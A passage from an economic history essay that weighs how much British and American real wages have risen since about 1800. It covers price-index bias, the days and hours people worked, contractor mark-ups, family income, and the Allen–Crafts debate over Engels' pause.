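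Light contributes almost nothing to those totals. The lighting researcher Jeff Tsao, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), calculates that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of GDP on light for 300 years. Its share is so small that correcting the price of light by a factor of 1,600 lowers the whole price index by only about 5%, which changes the rise in real wages from 13-fold to just under 14-fold. If light's share of spending were doubled, the rise would still be less than 15-fold. Nearly all of the difference between 13 and 40, or between 13 and 190, therefore comes from what Nordhaus assumed about everything else.

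Few other goods got cheaper by as much as light did. The price of cars, adjusted for quality and general inflation, fell by about 5% a year between 1906 and 1940, a sixfold fall in total, but light kept getting cheaper at nearly that pace for two centuries. The gains for more ordinary goods were far smaller. An average American worker needed 260 hours to earn enough for a bicycle from the Montgomery Ward catalogue in 1895 and about 7 hours in 1997, a 36-fold gain. The gain was eightfold for a hairbrush and about twofold for a Steinway piano, while a sterling silver teaspoon took more work to buy in 1997 than in 1895. The work needed to buy a given amount of light fell about 1,800-fold over almost the same period.

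Charles Hulten, who commented on Nordhaus's paper, tested the results by working backwards from disposable income per American in 1991, which was about $17,200. Dividing by 13 gives an income in 1800 of about $1,300 in 1991 dollars, dividing by 40 gives $430, and dividing by 190 gives $90. It is hard to believe that Americans in 1800 lived no better than someone would have in 1991 on $90 a year, or 25 cents a day, for food, clothing, fuel and everything else.

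Bresnahan and Gordon think such results partly reflect a bias towards modern tastes. People today value cars highly because they live in suburbs built around them, whereas their great-grandparents could walk to the shops. Valuing the car by today's needs is like using final-year weights, and it overstates the gain. Nordhaus's low-bias figure is less vulnerable to these objections than his high-bias one, but it is still an educated guess.

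### How large is the bias in official indexes?

The Boskin Commission estimated that the American CPI would overstate the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. For the years just before 1996 it put the error at about 1.3 points. Winship reports newer estimates, published in 2018 by Brent Moulton, a former government statistician.

| Source of bias (percentage points a year) | Boskin Commission, 1996 | Moulton, 2018 |
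|---|---|---|
| Switching between categories, such as from apples to oranges | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Switching within a category, such as between kinds of apple | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| New products and better quality | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Switching to cheaper shops | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Other sources | – | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.85 |

The second row fell because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the CPI, changed its formula in 1999 to allow for most switching within categories. The largest item, quality, has always been the most disputed. The bureau already adjusted for quality when one product replaced another, and two of its economists examined the issue in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index* (Moulton and Moses, 1997). An article in The New York Review of Books reported that these adjustments were so large that some economists thought the bureau might be overstating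 improvements by as much as the commission thought it understated them. Robert Gordon, a member of the commission, later cut its figure for quality and new products from 0.60 to 0.43, after research found that the indexes for housing and clothing had understated price increases. Mark Bils's estimate was much higher, at around 2 points a year for quality change alone.

Better data could narrow the range. Hausman argues that statisticians need data on quantities as well as prices, because the amount people buy shows how much they value a new product or a cheaper shop. But some things that affect living standards, such as crime, are not bought or sold. When crime rises, spending on locks and guards raises measured consumption, although it only restores the safety people had before. The commission considered such losses and concluded that longer lives and greater choice more than offset them.

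Winship, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, combined estimates like these into a new index. Between 1973 and 2023, the average hourly wage of American production and non-supervisory workers rose by 2% when adjusted for inflation using the CPI. It rose by 30% using the government's other main consumer index, which allows for consumers switching between categories and covers a wider range of spending, and by 61.5% using Winship's. The difference between 2% and 30% comes mainly from methods that government statisticians already use. The difference between 30% and 61.5% depends much more on judgments about quality and new goods, so it deserves less confidence.

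Long series that join nineteenth-century prices to the published CPI also contain the CPI's old errors, because the bureau does not revise past values. For example, its former treatment of homeowners' costs mixed the price of shelter with mortgage rates and the value of a house as an investment, which added 0.66 percentage points a year to measured inflation between 1967 and 1982.

Extending a modern rate of bias back to 1820 is riskier. The commission's figures for quality and new products imply a smaller bias in 1980 than in 1996, so the rate is not constant even over sixteen years. DeLong notes that official figures imply an eightfold rise in American output per worker between the Civil War and 1998. Adding a bias of about one percentage point a year makes the rise 32-fold, and the average worker of 1867 as poor as a very poor American of 1998. DeLong finds that unreasonable, because someone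 so poor could not afford most of the new goods that are supposed to explain the difference. The gains from new goods therefore depend on income, and a correction that suits the average worker may be too large for a labourer.

Even so, a small bias would be enough to bring Britain's multiple up to the think tank ITIF's "at least 15 to 20 times". An error of about a third of a percentage point a year, less than half of Moulton's total for the United States, would raise it from 11 to 20. If "real wages" means what pay can buy once new and better goods are counted, ITIF's range is plausible for the average British worker, although it is higher than the published series show.

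### Measuring wages in food

Some fixed baskets err in the opposite direction and overstate wage growth. The most extreme contain only staple food. The Adam Smith Institute's *We did something right in the 20th century then* quotes DeLong's estimates of what an unskilled London worker could buy with a day's pay: about 2,500 kilocalories in 1600, 3,500 in 1800, 5,000 in 1870 and 2.4 million today. By those estimates, the wage has risen almost 700-fold since 1800.

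The last figure is surely too high. The earlier ones seem to count bread and the modern one potatoes, and 2.4 million kilocalories is about three tonnes of potatoes. A day's pay of £100 would buy that much only if potatoes cost about 3p a kilogram. A more cautious calculation still gives 200 times the figure for 1800. If flour costs 50p a kilogram, £100 buys 200 kilograms, or about 700,000 kilocalories.

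The reason is that food became cheap relative to almost everything else. This is consistent with the bread and cloth example, where the older basket gave the smaller rise in wages, because that basket held everything the first worker bought. A basket of pure calories leaves out the rent, fuel and clothing that even poor Londoners paid for in 1800.

The subsistence ratios used for world comparisons have a milder form of the same fault, so they are better for comparing poor workers in different places than for measuring how much a rich country's wages have risen.

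### Housing, care and schooling

Other things have hardly become cheaper in terms of the work needed to pay for them. Suppose a teacher earns the average wage and teaches 20 children. An hour of teaching then costs three minutes of an average worker's pay per child, however much wages rise, as long as teachers' pay rises with them. If the class shrinks to 15, the cost rises to four minutes. The same calculation applies to an hour of nursing.

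Housing has also had little of the productivity growth that made goods cheap. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) place residential real estate among America's "non-market services", where labour productivity had essentially stagnated for thirty years while growing faster in market services such as finance. Houses also need land, and builders cannot make more of it.

Care is a less clear case than teaching, because medicine can now do things that no amount of money could once buy. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the early nineteenth century, died of an abscess. DeLong points out that in 1998 less than $10 of antibiotics and fifteen minutes of a nurse's time could have cured it. A nurse's time has not become cheaper relative to other people's wages, but a nurse can now do much more with it.

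### One country's wages under different prices

The table compares deflators for American wages between 1800 and 1992. Its baseline, Nordhaus's conventional estimate of a 13-fold rise, is low. Officer's series, which also uses consumer prices but counts benefits, shows a 37-fold rise from 1800 to 2006. The choice of wage series can therefore matter almost as much as Nordhaus's low-bias correction.

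| Deflator | Real wage multiple, 1800–1992 | Why it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' time, if their pay kept pace and class sizes stayed the same | 1 | No productivity growth in teaching |
| Conventional consumer prices | 13 | Misses much of the gain from new and better goods |
| The same, with the price of light corrected | about 14 | Light is a tiny share of spending |
| The same, less 0.85 points of inflation a year from 1900 | about 28 | Extends Moulton's modern estimate back to 1900 |
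| Nordhaus's low-bias prices | 40 | Assumes moderate bias across many goods |
| The same conventional prices, less 1.1 points a year from 1800 | about 105 | Extends the Boskin Commission's estimate back to 1800 |
| Nordhaus's high-bias prices | 190 | Assumes large bias across many goods |
| Light alone | 45,000 | Uses one exceptionally improved good |

Using first-year spending weights, adding new products late, and missing quality improvements or shoppers' switches to cheaper shops all lower the measured multiple. Using last-year weights or baskets of staple food, valuing old inventions by modern needs, and leaving out losses such as higher crime all raise it. In conventional indexes, the biases that lower the multiple almost certainly outweigh those that raise it, so 13 is probably too low for this wage series. The multiple would exceed 100 only if bias had been at least as high as modern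 rates throughout the nineteenth century, when workers spent far more of their pay on food and other goods that changed little.

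## Whose pay is counted, and for how much work?

Before governments collected wage statistics, the best pay records came from building sites, so most early series give the daily pay of men in the urban building trades. Carvalhal and colleagues object that most societies were then mainly rural and that urban labourers were a small, often relatively well-paid group. They cite Blondé and Geens, who compared builders' wages in the southern Low Countries with tax records. When builders' real wages rose, builders also tended to move up the income distribution, so some of the gain was specific to builders.

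To turn a day rate into a yearly income, historians have to guess how many days people worked. They usually assume 250, which is a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. Kathryn Gary estimates that the typical working year in early modern Sweden, where building and farm work nearly stopped in winter, was no more than 150 days. Hans-Joachim Voth used the times at which London court witnesses went to and left work to estimate a working year of 208 days in the 1750s and 306 in 1800. According to *Did women have an industrious revolution?*, Voth's evidence has shortcomings and historians should treat it much more cautiously. At 20 pence a day, close to an English farm labourer's rate in the 1820s, 150 days' work brings in £12.50 and 306 days' work £25.50.

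The guess about how many days men worked each year affects growth as well as levels. Clark assumes a constant 300 days, which leaves out any change in the working year between the 1820s and the 1860s. If men worked 250 days in the 1820s and 300 by the 1860s, Clark's figure for the 1820s is too high, and his 11-fold rise to 2010 becomes 13-fold.

### Men hired by the year

Humphries and Weisdorf avoid guessing how many days people worked each year by using payments to men hired by the year. They collected 6,800 such payments to unskilled English workers between 1260 and 1850 from sources such as estate accounts and diaries. They left out London and anyone with managerial duties or specialist training, and used a regression to adjust for differences between regions and types of job.

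Many of these men also received board and lodging. Humphries and Weisdorf value it at the cost of Robert Allen's "respectability" basket, which supplies 2,500 kilocalories a day, including meat and beer, along with linen, candles, fuel and an allowance for rent. They add this to the cash wage and divide the total by the cost of the same basket:

real yearly income = (cash wage + cost of a year's basket) / cost of a year's basket = 1 + cash wage / cost of a year's basket

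In the 1820s the cash wage averaged 5,010 pence and the basket cost 1,905 pence, so the cash bought 2.6 baskets. Board and lodging always count as one more basket, which brings the total income to 3.6 baskets but means the series misses any improvement in the food or rooms that employers provided.

To apply the result to day labourers, Humphries and Weisdorf assume that men could move between yearly and daily work, so that both kinds paid about the same over a year. Dividing the yearly income by the day rate then gives the number of days a day labourer must have worked.

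| Decade | Income of men hired by the year (baskets) | Day rate × 250 days (baskets) | Implied days of work | Yearly payments in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780s | 2.89 | 2.37 | 305 | 152 |
| 1800s | 2.86 | 2.24 | 320 | 29 |
| 1820s | 3.62 | 2.64 | 344 | 69 |
| 1840s | 3.83 | 2.71 | 353 | 20 |

By this measure, unskilled men in the 1820s were more than a third better off than the 250-day assumption implies. Real income rose by 27% between the 1800s and the 1820s, but by only 6% between the 1820s and the 1840s.

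Growth is faster when measured between single years, from 3.29 baskets in 1820 to 4.03 in 1850, a rise of 22%. The yearly figures divide a decade's average pay by each year's prices, so within a decade they change only when prices do. Allen's series, as Crafts reproduces it, rises by 33% over the same thirty years. Humphries and Weisdorf find more growth than Allen over the Industrial Revolution as a whole (35% against 18% between 1780 and 1840), but less after 1820. Using a gain of 22% instead of 33% for the first thirty years of a long series would lower an 11-fold total to about tenfold.

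Crafts sees "no good reason" to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's wage data, or Clark's, to the older series by Feinstein that Allen used. He doesn't explain why, but the table gives grounds for caution. The figure for the 1840s rests on only 20 payments. A working year of 353 days is also hard to believe, since it leaves 12 days off in a year with 52 Sundays. Part of the explanation may be that the recorded day rates exclude harvest work, which paid more, so a labourer with harvest earnings needed fewer days to match a yearly income. Men hired by the year may also have earned more than day labourers. Humphries and Weisdorf test the opposite case, in which day labourers earned 5% more in this period, and find that it barely changes the results.

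Other historians doubt that so much paid work existed. According to the Economic History Society's *How many days a year did people work in England*, John Hatcher and others consider it fanciful to assume even 270 paid days a year before the Industrial Revolution.

### What building workers were really paid

Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, re-examined the accounts behind the standard series of London builders' day rates for 1650 to 1800. By the mid-seventeenth century, the institutions that kept those accounts had largely stopped hiring builders directly. They paid contractors, who billed a price for each man's day, and historians mistook those prices for wages.

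The price a contractor charged for a man's work had to cover more than the man's pay. Clients at Westminster Abbey and Greenwich Hospital typically paid 15 to 30 months late and could reduce the bill, and the contractor also had to pay for overseers, premises and tools. Stephenson estimates that these costs took 19.5% to 26% of a bill, or roughly 30% to 36% including a 10% profit for the contractor.

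Stephenson found the pay books of William Kempster, a mason contractor at St Paul's Cathedral. Between 1700 and 1708, the standard wage series averages 32.8 pence a day for craftsmen and 25 for labourers. Kempster's masons typically got 26 pence, and labourers at St Paul's about 17. She concludes that London building workers earned 20% to 30% less than historians had thought.

Kempster's own margin was smaller, at about 13% of the 30 pence he charged the cathedral for a mason. The rest of the gap arises because the standard series draws on sites that charged more. Richard Jennings, a carpenter contractor at St Paul's, had a larger margin of 27%. He charged 15 shillings a week for each man and paid 11 on average.

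Allen replied by defending his view that England was a high-wage economy, using piece rates (payment by the amount of work done) as evidence of what men earned. Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, accepts that the piece rates are significant but denies that they can support his view. She maintains that his day rates are not wages and that English pay was no higher than elsewhere in Europe.

The error distorts measured growth since 1820 only if its proportional size changed over time. If contractors had always kept a fifth of the recorded rate, measured growth would be unaffected. But modern figures record what workers are actually paid. If contractors kept a fifth of the recorded rate in the 1820s and the modern figure is correct, an 11-fold rise would really be about 14-fold. That is an upper estimate for Clark's series because it also uses farm and mining wages. Stephenson's own evidence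 stops in 1800, though she cites research that found a 20% mark-up on building wages in the nineteenth century too.

A later paper by Stephenson (2018), *Looking for work?*, uses Kempster's books to argue that builders also worked far fewer days than historians assume. Of the 179 men in the books, 120 were on his team for less than a year. Some of those who left may have found work on another site, so one contractor's books cannot show a man's whole year. Irregular work extended beyond eighteenth-century building to nineteenth-century mining. Solomon (2023), in *Work and earning in the nineteenth century*, finds varied and unpredictable earnings in 12,000 fortnightly pay entries from a colliery in north-east England.

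If Stephenson's findings hold for 1820, real wages started lower and have grown more since, while Humphries and Weisdorf's series implies the opposite. Taking both into account, British real wages have plausibly risen to roughly 10 to 14 times their 1820 level.

### Women, children and family income

Most long-run wage series cover only men. Women's pay was usually much lower, although the gap varied widely. Carvalhal and colleagues report that women in India typically earned about half of men's pay for the same kind of work between the sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and sometimes 70% or 80%. In one occupation in Bombay's textile mills in the 1920s and 1930s, women earned 92% of men's pay.

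Spinning and domestic service were two of the main kinds of women's work in Britain. Humphries and Schneider constructed the first long-run wage series for hand spinning. In *Losing the thread* (2020), they defend their finding that spinners did not share in the high wages Allen describes. Moritz Kaiser, whose work Carvalhal and colleagues summarise, finds that employers' growing power over the labour market held down female servants' wages during early industrialisation.

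When the gap between men's and women's pay narrows, women's wages have grown faster than men's. If men's pay rose tenfold while women's went from half of men's to nine-tenths, women's pay rose 18-fold.

Family income can grow more slowly than either. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that a couple with three children needed 3.25 respectability baskets. An unskilled man's yearly income first reached that level in the nineteenth century, and in 1820 it was only just enough. Most families therefore depended on wives' and children's earnings. This was still true in parts of Europe a century later. Marco-Gracia and Delgado find that in working-class households in Zaragoza in 1924, the male head earned 40% of the income, his wife about 25% and their sons about 30%.

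At those proportions, a family's income was 2.5 times the father's pay. A modern couple with equal pay earns twice what one of them does. If British families in 1820 had resembled Zaragoza's, an 11-fold rise in individual pay would have raised family income only about ninefold. The children would also be at school instead of at work, a gain that income doesn't measure.

### The fall in working hours

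People now work far fewer hours for their yearly pay. In a chapter for the OECD, Gilmore describes a dramatic fall in yearly hours in its member countries since the nineteenth century. Citing research by Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, he attributes the fall to more holidays and days off and a much shorter working week.

Workers in early American factories worked six days a week, for little more than 11 hours a day in midwinter and over 13 in April, according to research by Ben Schneider that Carvalhal and colleagues summarise. At 12 hours a day for 50 weeks, that comes to 3,600 hours a year, compared with about 1,700 for a modern full-time job of 37 hours a week for 46 weeks.

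The multiple by which real wages rose in Clark's figures depends on whether pay is measured by the hour or by the year. If the average British earner worked 3,000 hours a year in the 1820s (300 ten-hour days) and 1,700 in 2010, the multiple for hourly pay is about 1.8 times the multiple for annual pay.

| | 1820s | 2010 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per year (2010 pounds) | 2,125 | 23,504 | 11.1 |
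| Assumed hours per year | 3,000 | 1,700 | 0.57 |
| Real earnings per hour (2010 pounds) | 0.71 | 13.83 | 19.5 |

In the same record, annual pay rises 11-fold and hourly pay nearly 20-fold. The hourly rise depends on how many hours people are assumed to have worked at the start. It is 16-fold if they worked 2,500 hours a year and more than 21-fold if they worked 3,300. All three hourly figures are at least as high as the bottom of the range that the think tank ITIF claims, even without correcting the price index.

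Hours also explain much of the apparent gap between Britain and the United States. Officer's 31-fold rise for American factory workers is in hourly pay, while the 11-fold British rise is in yearly pay. If the American working year shortened by the same proportion as the British one, American yearly pay rose about 18-fold. The American multiple is then about 1.6 times the British one, whether pay is measured by the hour or by the year, and not nearly three times, as it appears when 31 is compared with 11.

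The hourly multiple is the better measure of pay for a given amount of work, and the yearly multiple is the better measure of what a worker can spend. The difference between them is a real gain when workers get it as free evenings and holidays, but not when they work short hours because they cannot find more work.

### Benefits and taxes

Workers have always received some of their pay in forms other than cash. Officer estimates that American real wages rose 31-fold with benefits included and 23-fold without. He counts no benefits before 1900, although workers then were often paid partly in goods. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that board and lodging made up 28% of the income of English men hired by the year in the 1820s. A series that left out board and lodging at the start but counted all forms of pay at the end would overstate growth by nearly 40%.

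Wages could also be worth less than their face value. Some early American factories delayed payment or paid in credit that workers could spend only at the company store.

Clark and Officer both measure pay before income tax. If a worker paid no income tax in the 1820s and a quarter of earnings in 2010, an 11-fold rise before tax would be about eightfold after tax. But the after-tax figure understates the gain in living standards, because modern taxes pay for schools, health care and pensions. Taxes on goods need no adjustment, since consumer prices already include them.

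### Typical workers and unskilled workers

An average can rise because more people hold well-paid jobs, even if no job pays more. Crafts reports that Britain's lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Workers' families made up about 61% at both dates, so the median family was almost certainly still one of them. The growth of the lower middle class would therefore have raised average income without raising the median much.

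Clark's series includes a similar shift after 1870, because he makes an addition each year for salaried workers. These additions raise the final figure by about 18%. Without them, real wages rise a little over ninefold instead of 11-fold, and the lower figure is a better guide to the gains of ordinary manual workers.

Whether unskilled workers gained more than skilled ones is harder to establish, partly because the early records don't clearly separate the two groups. Stephenson (2016), in *The pay of labourers and unskilled men on London building sites*, finds that the "labourers" in the London records were mostly semi-skilled and that many other men earned far less. Her other findings change the estimated skill premium, the extra pay that skilled workers receive. In the standard London series for 1700 to 1708, craftsmen earned about 31% more than labourers, compared with about 53% more at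 St Paul's.

The evidence since 1820 is patchy. Farm labourers, the worst-paid group in Clark's data, gained least up to the 1860s, and the American index of unskilled wages stops in 1940. But changes in the skill premium can have only a limited effect, smaller than that of the assumed fall in working hours. If craftsmen earned 53% more than labourers in 1820 and that premium had since disappeared, labourers' pay would have multiplied only about one and a half times as much as craftsmen's.

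## Have wages kept pace with output?

If labour's share of national income stays the same, the average product wage grows exactly as fast as output per worker. Over the past two centuries, they have grown at broadly similar rates, with long interruptions. In Britain before about 1840, workers' living standards rose more slowly than output, and historians disagree about whether owners took a larger share or food stayed expensive. In the United States, typical pay has grown much more slowly than output since the 1970s. At first this was mainly because better-paid workers gained more, but since 2000 labour's share has fallen too.

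### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after him and found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the whole 120 years output per worker rose about 2.8-fold and real wages 2.5-fold, so wages made up most of the gap after lagging for two generations.

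The pause was sharpest between 1800 and 1830, when Allen estimates that output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. The difference went to the owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. The annual return on capital rose from near 10% to more than 20%.

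Allen calculates profits as what remains of national income after wages and land rents, so any error in output or wages becomes an error in profits. He also does not adjust for the longer working year that Voth found. Part of the growth in output per worker may therefore have come from people working more days.

### How profits could rise before wages

An older explanation, from the economist Arthur Lewis, was that surplus farm workers keep industrial wages low until factories have absorbed them. Allen rejects this for Britain. Only 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801, compared with 75% to 80% in the poor countries Lewis was describing, and British wages were already high by world standards.

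Allen's own explanation starts from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. Allen estimates that it was only about 0.2 between labour and capital in 1810. Most industries still had only one practical way of working. Much investment also went into housing and other infrastructure, which a growing urban workforce needed in nearly fixed amounts.

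In Allen's model, a new technique lets each worker do the work of more than one. Suppose 100 workers use 100 workbenches, and a better method lets each of them do the work of 1.3. There is now the equivalent of 130 workers but still only 100 benches, so output can barely rise until somebody builds 30 more. Until then, benches are scarce relative to labour, and their owners can keep most of the gain.

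Their profits then pay for new benches. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all saving came from landlords and capitalists:

investment / national income = 0.138 × rent's share + 0.196 × profits' share

When income moves from workers, who save nothing, to capitalists, who save almost a fifth of theirs, investment rises. With Allen's income shares, the formula gives investment of 7.5% of national income in 1780 and 10.4% in 1860. Eventually capital grows as fast as the effective workforce, so it is no longer scarce and wages rise in line with productivity. Allen dates this change to the middle of the nineteenth century.

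He chose the rate of technical progress to make the model match actual output, and set its other parameters using the income shares of 1770 and 1860. The match with output is therefore not evidence for the model. But he did not impose the timing of the changes between those dates, and the model reproduces both the stagnation of wages and their later recovery.

Allen also simulated the period with one cause of change removed at a time. With productivity growth held at its pre-industrial rate, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not change. With no population growth, wages rose alongside output per worker without a pause, because savers no longer had to house and equip a growing workforce. But in reality the British population grew just as fast after 1860, and wages still rose. Allen concludes that population growth holds wages down only while capital is short.

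### Crafts's revision

Crafts argues that the pause was much milder and that labour's share did not fall after 1800. He first corrects Allen's figure of 46% for growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840. Allen's own sources imply 39%, and newer estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues give 38%. The 12% rise in wages comes from Feinstein's index, but with the cost-of-living index that Allen prefers, wages rose by 18%. These changes cut the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages from 34 percentage points to 20.

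The table compares the two sets of growth rates, in per cent a year. Allen's real wage is a consumption wage.

| Period | Allen: output per worker | Allen: real wage | Crafts: output per worker | Crafts: consumption wage | Crafts: product wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 (Crafts from 1770) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
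| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | – | – | – |

According to Crafts's figures, workers gained little before 1820 because output per worker grew little. It was only 15.9% higher in 1820 than in 1770, and consumption wages were 11.6% higher. The gap had widened by 1840, when output per worker was 43.9% above its 1770 level and consumption wages were 27.1% above theirs. Most of that gap had closed by 1850, when the figures were 54.3% and 48.9%.

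Output grew slowly despite the period's famous inventions. Crafts estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.32% a year between 1770 and 1800, 0.38% between 1800 and 1830, and 0.64% between 1830 and 1860. The inventions changed textiles, metals and machine-making most, but these industries employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851. Crafts accepts that machines ruined some groups, such as the handloom weavers, but thinks the whole economy changed too gradually to produce a large shift from wages to profits.

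### Why the deflator matters

Allen calculated labour's share by multiplying a wage adjusted for consumer prices by the number of workers, then dividing by output adjusted for output prices. This method is accurate only if the two sets of prices move together. In this period they did not, because cheaper cotton cloth lowered output prices more than the cost of living. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44%.

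Between 1800 and 1840, money wages rose by 16% relative to the cost of living and by 34% relative to the price of British output. Only the second figure, the growth of the product wage, is relevant to labour's share of income.

Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800 and adjusts it for the growth of product wages relative to output per worker. By 1840 product wages had grown by 34.2% and output per worker by 26.5%, so:

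labour share in 1840 = 55.8% × 1.342 / 1.265 = 59.2%

The last column below repeats his calculation with consumption wages, to show how much of his disagreement with Allen comes from the deflator.

| Labour share | Allen | Crafts | Crafts's method with consumption wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 55.9% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

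In 1840 the deflator accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points between Allen and Crafts. In 1860 it accounts for only about five of the 16. The rest comes largely from the newer output estimates, in which output per worker grew by 44% between 1800 and 1860. Allen's growth rates imply 69%. (Crafts's own indices imply a labour share of about 62% in 1860, slightly above the 60.2% he prints.)

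Allen had anticipated part of this objection by also calculating labour's share at current prices, which needs no deflator. He found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that calculation relies on national income estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, whose productivity figures Crafts rejects as much too high.

Other evidence supports Crafts, and a fall in labour's share to 44.4% by 1860 now looks very unlikely. Allen later estimated the share from social tables, in which contemporaries listed the size and income of each class. He found 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, and 55.1% in 1867. R. C. O. Matthews and colleagues put it at 57.8% in 1856.

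If labour's share did fall during early industrialisation, it probably fell before 1800. Crafts estimates that it fell from 61.0% in 1770 to 55.8% in 1800. Federico, Nuvolari and Vasta (2021), in *Inequality in Pre-Industrial Europe (1260–1850)*, estimate England's total wage bill from the numbers of men and women at work, their skills and the days they worked. They find that in 1798 labour's share was at its lowest in nearly six centuries, and that by 1838 it had partly recovered, to 46.5%. Their levels are much lower than Crafts's, but the timing is similar. They value wages at consumer prices, as Allen did, so the recovery does not depend on using product wages.

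In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860. This came at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Crafts calls this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche".

That is a problem for Allen's model, which needs income to move from people who save nothing to people who save a lot, because landlords already saved. With Crafts's income shares, Allen's saving formula gives investment of about 7% of national income in both 1780 and 1860, but actual investment had risen to about 10% by the 1850s. Allen estimated the saving rates from his own income shares, so a fair test would re-estimate them using Crafts's. Even so, if labour's share did not fall, the extra investment must have come mainly from capitalists saving more of their profits, or from some other source.

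### Other estimates of wage growth

Clark finds much faster wage growth than Allen, as do Humphries and Weisdorf. The table compares the main estimates for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by about 38%.

| Wage series | Rise in consumption wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

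Wages almost kept pace with output in Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, which cover unskilled men hired by the year. Wages grew faster in Clark's figures, with no pause.

Allen replies that Clark's result comes mainly from a new price index. Some of its components are better than Feinstein's and others are worse, and an index that combines the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. Even with Clark's index, Allen finds a pause, though a weaker one.

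Clark also thinks output grew more slowly than Allen believes, because Clark's estimates of property income in 1801 are higher than the tax returns imply. Allen objects that Clark's rents come from new leases. During an inflation like that of the Napoleonic Wars, rents on new leases rise before average rents do, so Clark may have overstated income in 1801 and understated the growth that followed.

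Humphries and Weisdorf's series implies that labour received about 70% of national income, a level that Federico and colleagues find somewhat implausible. Output per worker probably did grow faster than consumption wages before 1840, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which wage series is right.

### War, food prices and population

Some historians attribute the pause in wage growth to bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices in the early nineteenth century. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept prices high until Parliament repealed the laws in 1846. Allen sets these events aside because his model reproduces the pause without them.

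That is a weak reason to dismiss them, because a model can fit the record while leaving out something that mattered, especially when its author chose some of its parameters to match that record. Crafts's figures also strengthen the case for food prices, since expensive food would make consumption wages lag behind product wages. But repeal did not quickly close the gap. Between 1840 and 1850 consumption wages rose by 17% and product wages by 18%, so workers gained mainly because money wages rose faster than both sets of prices.

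Population growth put more lasting pressure on wages. It rose from 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could support growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 the population was about 35% larger than that rate would have allowed. He calculates that so many extra people would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier centuries, but wages instead rose by nearly 12%.

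This changes what can be inferred from the pause about the new technology. Wages grew slowly compared with output, but they would probably have fallen if output had not grown. Allen and Crafts agree on this but disagree about how much of the growth went to profits at workers' expense.

### From 1860 to 1973

By Allen's figures, real wages grew by 1.61% a year between 1860 and 1900, while output per worker grew by 1.03%. Labour's share of income returned to its late eighteenth-century level by about 1900, then fell again before the First World War.

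The choice of prices also matters. Cheap American grain lowered the cost of food in Britain after 1870, so consumption wages could outpace output without any rise in labour's share. Allen considers cheap food a secondary cause, because his model leaves out foreign trade and still roughly tracks wages after 1870. But it tracks income shares less well in those years. If Allen's method exaggerates the fall in labour's share before 1860, it may also exaggerate the later recovery.

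The largest shift of income towards labour came in the twentieth century. Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), estimates that capital received 35% to 40% of British national income for most of the nineteenth century and only 20% to 25% in the middle of the twentieth. Labour's share therefore rose from between 60% and 65% to between 75% and 80%. Tabarrok's claim that the share has been constant for more than 200 years is too strong, at least for Britain.

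A rise in labour's share from 62.5% to 77.5% raises the average product wage by 24%, a small part of the 11-fold rise in British real earnings since the 1820s.

Allen credits capital accumulation with spreading the gains after 1860. Once investors had built enough factories, houses and railways to match the new techniques, employers had to compete for workers. He thinks emigration to North America and Australasia also helped, though much less.

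Others credit political change. Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and gave trade unions secure legal status in 1871. In 1875 it ended criminal penalties for workers who broke their contracts. These reforms cannot have started the recovery in British wages, though they could have helped sustain it. On Crafts's figures, consumption wages were already growing slightly faster than output between 1830 and 1860.

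Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, compared British counties before and after the 1875 reform and found that wages rose more where employers had previously prosecuted more workers. Employers had apparently used the threat of prosecution to stop workers leaving for better pay.

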